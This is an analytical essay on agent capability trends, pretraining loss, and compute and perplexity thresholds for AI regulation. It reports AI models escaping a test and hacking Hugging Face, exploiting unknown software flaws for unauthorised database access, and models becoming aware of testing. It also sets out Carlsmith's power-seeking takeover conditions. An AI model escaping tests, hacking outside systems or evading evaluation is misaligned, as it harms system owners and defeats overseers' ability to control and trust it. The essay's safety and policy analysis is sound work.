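METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. From 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it doubled about every seven months.

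The 27 hours is close to Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year and well short of her revised one. But METR changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show which forecast was better. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had already warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the older tasks.

The page also lists common misunderstandings. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 27 hours. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the answers, whereas ordinary work is messier.

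In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent bias in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The growth rate of the horizons is therefore better established than their length.

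### The record of pretraining loss

Parameter counts for these models are secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI published another measure of how good its base models are, their pretraining loss. This loss, also called log-perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text before any later training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

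OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next fragment of code a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The later model started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

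*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Over most of that period, the time horizons of OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of about 60. The exception to the flat loss was GPT-4.5, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a much better agent that OpenAI released more than a year later.

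This is probably the strongest evidence that agentic skill can improve a lot without a better base model. But OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not correct for this, which could hide some improvement. The test text is also small. However, the measure did register GPT-4.5's extra size, so it can detect large differences in pretraining.

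Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss needs several times more computation than the last, so a steep acceleration is surprising.

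gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong contributor, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems right, because it fits what outsiders already knew and needs no new kind of progress. If it is correct, the size of training runs did matter in 2026, and OpenAI's earlier flat record shows a company that couldn't scale up for a while, which is different from one that had nothing to gain by it.

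Lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a bigger network, though, because better data and better algorithms also reduce it. Raschka suggests that some gains may come from choices such as how much code to include in the training text, and OpenAI's test measures only code prediction. He would like to see the same chart drawn against training compute, which would help separate the effects of efficiency and scale.

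### Why nobody can divide up the credit

At least four things have made agents better, and they mostly arrived together: training on tasks, longer reasoning, better pretraining and better scaffolds. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared. But within the same few months, developers were using more computation per answer, doing more reinforcement learning and letting models write out their reasoning. Another measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows five attempts and no tools, a kind of setting that developers hadn't focused their training on. This slightly favours training on tasks as the main cause, since a general rise in ability should have shown up there too.

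The timing of improvements at different companies also points to training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous page of short comments, noted in November 2026 that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. It tentatively attributes both changes to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The data are sparse, and the rival explanation is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

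Higher spending alone didn't produce sudden jumps. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and that reinforcement learning had greatly increased. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. He had thought an 8-hour horizon was a real possibility by then, but GPT-5 reached less than half of that.

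The choice between reasonable scaffolds seems to matter less. When METR moved its tests to new software, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. These changes are small compared with the growth since 2023. But both set-ups gave the model tools and a loop, and a model without either could hardly attempt most of the tasks.

Longer reasoning may explain why, in the 2026 data, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend but two broad capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR's researchers published in a note on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more. If a model with a better base makes poorer use of extra reasoning,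 its scores after long reasoning could stay on the old trend. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Anthropic has also published a loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems (Kaplan, 2026).

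Outsiders can't settle what larger scale adds to artificial agents while companies keep the relevant numbers secret. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The clean experiment would be to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, give them the same practice on tasks, and test them in the same scaffold. A large AI company could do this easily, and some probably have.

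### What size buys an agent

The evidence is clearest for breadth of knowledge. Storing facts takes parameters, GPT-4.5 knew many more facts than GPT-4o, and distilled models lose knowledge faster than reasoning skill. A small network can be excellent at repairing programs or playing StarCraft, but it can't store detailed knowledge of every subject.

How well a model transfers skills between subjects depends on the breadth of its training data and on how it is trained. Language models apply methods from one subject to another far more readily than OpenAI Five could have, because their training text covers both subjects. But R1's gains in mathematics carried over only weakly to program repairs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's latest tests, some of which required judgement.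 METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and today's very large models haven't fully closed the gap on other tasks.

Longer plans need fewer uncorrected mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability e, independently of the other steps. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of

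n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e steps

If an agent makes uncorrected mistakes in 1% of steps (e = 1%), the feasible task is 69 steps long. At 0.1%, it is 693 steps long, so a modest improvement in knowledge or care can lead to a large increase in the time horizon. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them does as well as one that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

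Real failures are less random than this. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails a task on every attempt is probably missing some knowledge or skill the task needs. More attempts won't supply it, but a larger model or more relevant training might.

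The same goes for recovering from unfamiliar errors. An agent can learn from practice to read an error message, undo its last change and try something else, and small models trained on program repairs do this well. When the error comes from something it has never practised on, such as an expired security certificate on another company's server, retrying isn't enough, and the agent has to recognise the cause from text it was trained on. Larger models ought to be better at this, but published tests mostly count finished tasks and don't record how agents recovered from errors.

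## What insects imply for predicting dangerous agentic capabilities

Governments mostly decide which AI models to watch by how much computation went into training them. Research on insects suggests an argument that size is the wrong thing to watch:

1. Insects pursue goals.
2. Insects have small networks.
3. So a network can support agency without a large number of parameters.
4. So an AI model could gain agentic capabilities without getting bigger.
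5. So forecasts and rules based on size can miss the models that matter.

The argument's first steps are sound. A fly can store a direction and return to it, and a bee, with perhaps a billion synapses, can fly home by a route it has never taken. So agency doesn't need a large network, as long as "agency" means the parts of it that insects have. The later steps are harder to defend, because the agents that people worry about can do a great deal that a bee can't.

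### Three conditions for a dangerous agent

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra used in her forecast, has also described the kind of AI system that could permanently take power away from people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he gives it three properties, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out all three in full:

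- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

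| Condition | Insects | Conventional chess program | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | no | better than any person, but chess brings little power | arguably, in fields such as mathematics and finding software flaws |
| Agentic planning | a little at most | yes, within a game | yes, on many long software tasks |
| Strategic awareness | no | no | they know a lot about power, but it is unclear how far they use this in planning |

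Among insects, bees come closest to planning. A bee's home vector is a very simple model of the world, and the bee can combine two vectors into a new shortcut. But nobody has shown an insect putting together several new steps that had never earned it a reward.

Carlsmith's three conditions are demanding because he was writing about the loss of human control over the future. An agent can do serious harm without meeting all of them. A program that breaks into hospital computers needs skill and persistence, but it needn't understand politics. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

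Carlsmith also allows that many smaller systems working together could have advanced capability. A rule applied to one model at a time could miss such a group, even if it were more dangerous than any of its members.

### Whether insects have the wrong kind of agency

Insects lack the properties that make an agent most dangerous, and size helps most with those properties. An agent with strategic awareness has to know how companies, banks, governments and computer networks work. Storing that much knowledge takes a lot of parameters, and the learning synapses in a fly's mushroom body could hold at most a tiny part of it. So the claim that agency doesn't need size is true mainly of the kinds of agency that pose little danger.

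One reply is that an AI model can acquire knowledge and persistence separately. The chatbots of 2023 already had broad knowledge but lacked the ability to keep working towards a goal. A few dozen cells steer a fly towards its goal, so the part of a brain that keeps an animal on course can be tiny compared with the rest. If something similar is true of language models, developers could add persistence to a knowledgeable model without making it larger.

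The comparison with insects is only a loose analogy, since a compass direction is a much simpler goal than a working payroll program. AI models themselves provide better evidence. DeepSeek's R1 is far better at mathematics than V3 with the same number of parameters, and OpenAI's small o3-mini beat the very large GPT-4.5 at repairing programs. These results are enough to accept that agentic skill can grow while size stays the same, though insects make this less surprising.

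### Evolution as hidden scale

An insect's brain is small, but evolution took an enormous amount of computation to produce it. Cotra estimated that animals did roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation over the course of evolution, about 10¹⁵ times as much as the largest training runs that current laws mention. Only a small part of that went into the ancestors of bees, and much of natural selection acted on traits other than behaviour, such as disease resistance. Even so, finding a bee's inherited wiring probably took far more computation than any AI model has used.

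This objection seriously weakens the argument, because it means that insects combine a small network with a very large amount of training. They are therefore evidence against judging models by parameter count, but not against judging them by training compute, which is what the laws use.

But copying the result of a long search can take much less computation than the search did. Each bee grows a working brain from its genome without repeating its species' evolution, and a distilled model learns methods that a larger model has already found. A regulator who counts only the computation used to train the distilled model will miss nearly all of the search behind it.

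If evolution counts as hidden scale, the first AI model with a given dangerous capability will probably come from a developer with a lot of computing power. After that, other developers could get the same capability with much less.

### Predictive without being necessary

Large size can be a good warning sign of danger even if small models can be dangerous too. Suppose 12 of 20 large models and 4 of 80 small ones are dangerous. A large model then has a 60% chance of being dangerous, and a small one has a 5% chance. By inspecting only the large models, regulators would find three-quarters of the dangerous ones (12 of 16) while inspecting a fifth of all models.

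Among models trained in the same way, size predicts capability. DeepSeek's distilled models scored higher as they grew from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and game-playing networks improved with size if they also got more training. Size predicts capability much less reliably when models are trained differently.

Now suppose that better training methods spread, so that 16 of the large models and 24 of the small ones are dangerous. A large model is still far more likely to be dangerous than a small one (80% against 30%), but inspecting only the large models would now miss 24 of the 40 dangerous ones (60%). Rules based on size can therefore miss dangerous models, and how many they miss depends on how quickly training methods improve and how quickly other developers get hold of them.

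### Small networks that control weapons

Some small systems are dangerous because of what they control. In 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping a torpedo called Fido, which had four underwater microphones around its body. It steered towards the loudest propeller noise, much as Webb's robot crickets turned towards a song, and it sank submarines that year. Fido used feedback control, with no real planning and no learned parameters.

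Modern drones can do something similar with a camera. A person picks the target, and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the radio link. This takes software that recognises objects, which can be very small. YOLOv8n, a popular object detector, has about 3.2 million parameters. It processes one picture with about 8.7 × 10⁹ FLOP, and training costs about three times as much per picture because the program also has to adjust the weights. Its developers trained it on 118,000 pictures, 500 times each:

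118,000 × 500 × 3 × 8.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is several million times lower than the lowest threshold in the main AI laws. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover the software in ordinary doorbell cameras. A weapon like this is dangerous because it carries explosives and because an army can buy thousands of them, so any rules need to apply to the weapon. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that are only for military use anyway.

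We can learn little from these cases about when general-purpose models will become dangerous, because a torpedo's abilities don't carry over to new tasks. The cases do show that small size alone doesn't make a network safe.

### Compute thresholds and the law

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a model's developer has extra legal duties. For a language model, a good approximation is:

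training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training text

The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each fragment and about four to work out how to change the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count.

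The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

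California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about the safety of new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed safety framework.

By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

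Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The incident is an example of a size-based rule missing a dangerous agent. However, a lower threshold might not have covered it either, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk.

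### For and against the thresholds

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, see them as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, alongside other tools. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so regulators can act before the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers use thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify models in advance.

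Large training runs are also expensive and hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a real training run, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and cost about $140 million at two dollars per chip per hour. A threshold at that level exempts nearly all universities and small companies.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and she expected fixed thresholds to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 outperformed it with 8 billion. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the small Llama about 7 × 10²³, about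 a fifth as much.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three ways to get more capability without a large training run:

- The model can do more computation when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best.
- Distillation can give a small model abilities similar to those of a large one.
- Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

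Laws usually count the computation used for fine-tuning, but they can't easily count the computation a model uses when it answers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) was early to point out that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, while companies were turning to reasoning instead.

Hooker's argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024. According to IT之家, McCandlish said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently, so his proposal doesn't look self-serving.

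He was speaking of most models, though. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment page, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters won't work if smaller, unmonitored clusters can train dangerous models. The concern is serious, but a small cluster is enough only for someone who also has Anthropic's algorithms.

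Lowering a threshold helps only for a while. Since 2020, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for the same result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

Thresholds can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator could review dozens of unremarkable models and miss a more capable one just below the threshold.

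### A large model and a small one

An invented example shows how thresholds can rank two models in the wrong order. One company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion word fragments and teaches it only to hold conversations. Another trains a model with 50 billion parameters on the same amount of text, then gives it 10 million practice tasks with tools, each about 50,000 fragments long. Practice takes about 8 operations per parameter for each fragment, because the model has to write the fragment before learning from it.

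Suppose also that the large model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps and the small one in 2%, because it knows less. The large model repairs a fifth of its mistakes. The small one has practised checking its work and repairs 95% of them. If each step is equivalent to two minutes of skilled human work, the earlier formula for the longest task that an agent finishes half the time gives these results:

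| | Large model | Small model | Large model after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 1 trillion |
| FLOP for text | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP for practice | none | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 0.8% of steps | 0.1% of steps | 0.05% of steps |
| Steps at 50% success | 86 | 693 | 1,386 |
| Equivalent human time | 2.9 hours | 23 hours | 46 hours |

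The large model exceeds both the European and the Californian thresholds and the small model exceeds neither, although the small model can handle tasks eight times as long. A rule based on parameters would also rank them in the wrong order.

However, the last column shows why the large model is still worth watching. Giving it the same practice would use only about 3% more computation than the company has already spent, and it would then overtake the small model. Its size is a poor guide to what it can do now, but a better guide to what its owner could train it to do in a few weeks. I made up the error rates to produce a clear result, and with less practice the small model could easily have done worse than the large one.

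 If it repaired only half of its mistakes, for example, it would manage 69 steps.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different yardstick, the perplexity of a model after pretraining. Perplexity is another way of writing the pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain about the next fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

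On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company didn't comply.

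Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute. If a company finds a better algorithm, its models can improve without using more computation. That improvement lowers their loss, and so their perplexity, but a compute threshold misses it. A METR employee quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase called perplexity much better than compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing AI safety writer, objecting that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

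Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that he welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three problems with using the loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures.

A model's loss doesn't reflect what it learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on an index of overall capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was the better agent.

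Developers could also cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

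Companies' losses are hard to compare even if nobody cheats, because each company splits text into fragments differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same page. If one splits the page into 1,300 fragments and the other into 1,600, their losses per fragment are 0.77 and 0.63. The second model would be past Pachocki's window and the first wouldn't have reached it. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this if everyone used the same text.

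Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their capability scores depended on the loss of the base model and on the release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall:

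6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

If these models were representative, progress would continue at about half its previous speed. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. But some open-weight models may have learned from the outputs of stronger closed models, and that source of progress would weaken if the limit applied to the closed models too. Ivanov doubts that the result will carry over to the leading companies.

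Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan wants to add three: a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan's figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are good evidence that loss can't be the main measure for agents, but they aren't evidence against using it as one of several.

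### Other ways to predict danger

Some of the main measures are available before a model is finished and others only afterwards, and each can miss something.

| Measure | When a developer knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training | better algorithms, distillation, longer reasoning |
| Pretraining loss | after the first stage of training | reinforcement learning, scaffolds |
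| Time horizon | after training | work that software can't check, and whether a skill is harmful |
| Dangerous-capability tests | after training | abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| Goal-directedness | after training | how capable the model is overall |

Time horizons measure extended action directly, which neither compute nor loss does. They also allow rough forecasts. Epoch AI works with the logarithm of the time horizon because it rises in roughly a straight line. Suppose that an attack on a power company would take a skilled team 200 hours of work. Starting from METR's 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach that length in

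log₂(200 / 27) × 3.6 ≈ 10 months

This assumes that the trend continues and that attacks resemble METR's tasks. The second assumption is doubtful because a power company, unlike a METR task, may notice the intruder. A horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a much lower success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred targets.

Dangerous-capability tests measure harmful abilities directly. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models on persuasion, hacking, spreading copies of themselves and reasoning about their own situation. They found no strong dangerous capabilities. When a model got stuck, they sometimes let an expert choose among several of its suggestions to estimate how far it was from succeeding. If an expert has to pick the best of 16 suggestions at three points in a task, the model would get through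 all three by luck about once in 16³ = 4,096 attempts. Testers can track that number across models and get some warning before a model succeeds alone.

A model may be able to do more than such tests reveal. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make a reassuring result harder to trust.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, measured how much of its ability a language model uses when it has a goal. They first tested each model on small parts of a task, such as estimating the height of blocks or carrying out a plan, and used the results to predict how well it could do on the whole task. The score compares this with what it achieved. Suppose that a model stacking blocks at random would build a tower 10 centimetres high, that its skills would allow 20 and that it builds 15:

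(15 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.5

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

A capable model with a low score can look harmless, but training that makes it more persistent could quickly change that, as in the invented example. An insect might instead have few abilities but a strong tendency to use them on whatever it is pursuing. Everitt's measure is the only one in the table that separates ability from the tendency to use it, but his tasks were simple and nobody yet knows whether a high score predicts harm.

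The remaining approach is to leave a margin for improvements that come after training. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed improvements such as tools, better prompts and scaffolds, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

A regulator worried about models at 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore allow for a twentyfold gain and start checking at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would include the small model in the invented example, which took 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, along with many harmless ones. The regulator would then need a quick test to tell them apart, and a short set of agentic tasks would probably work better than any further measure of size.
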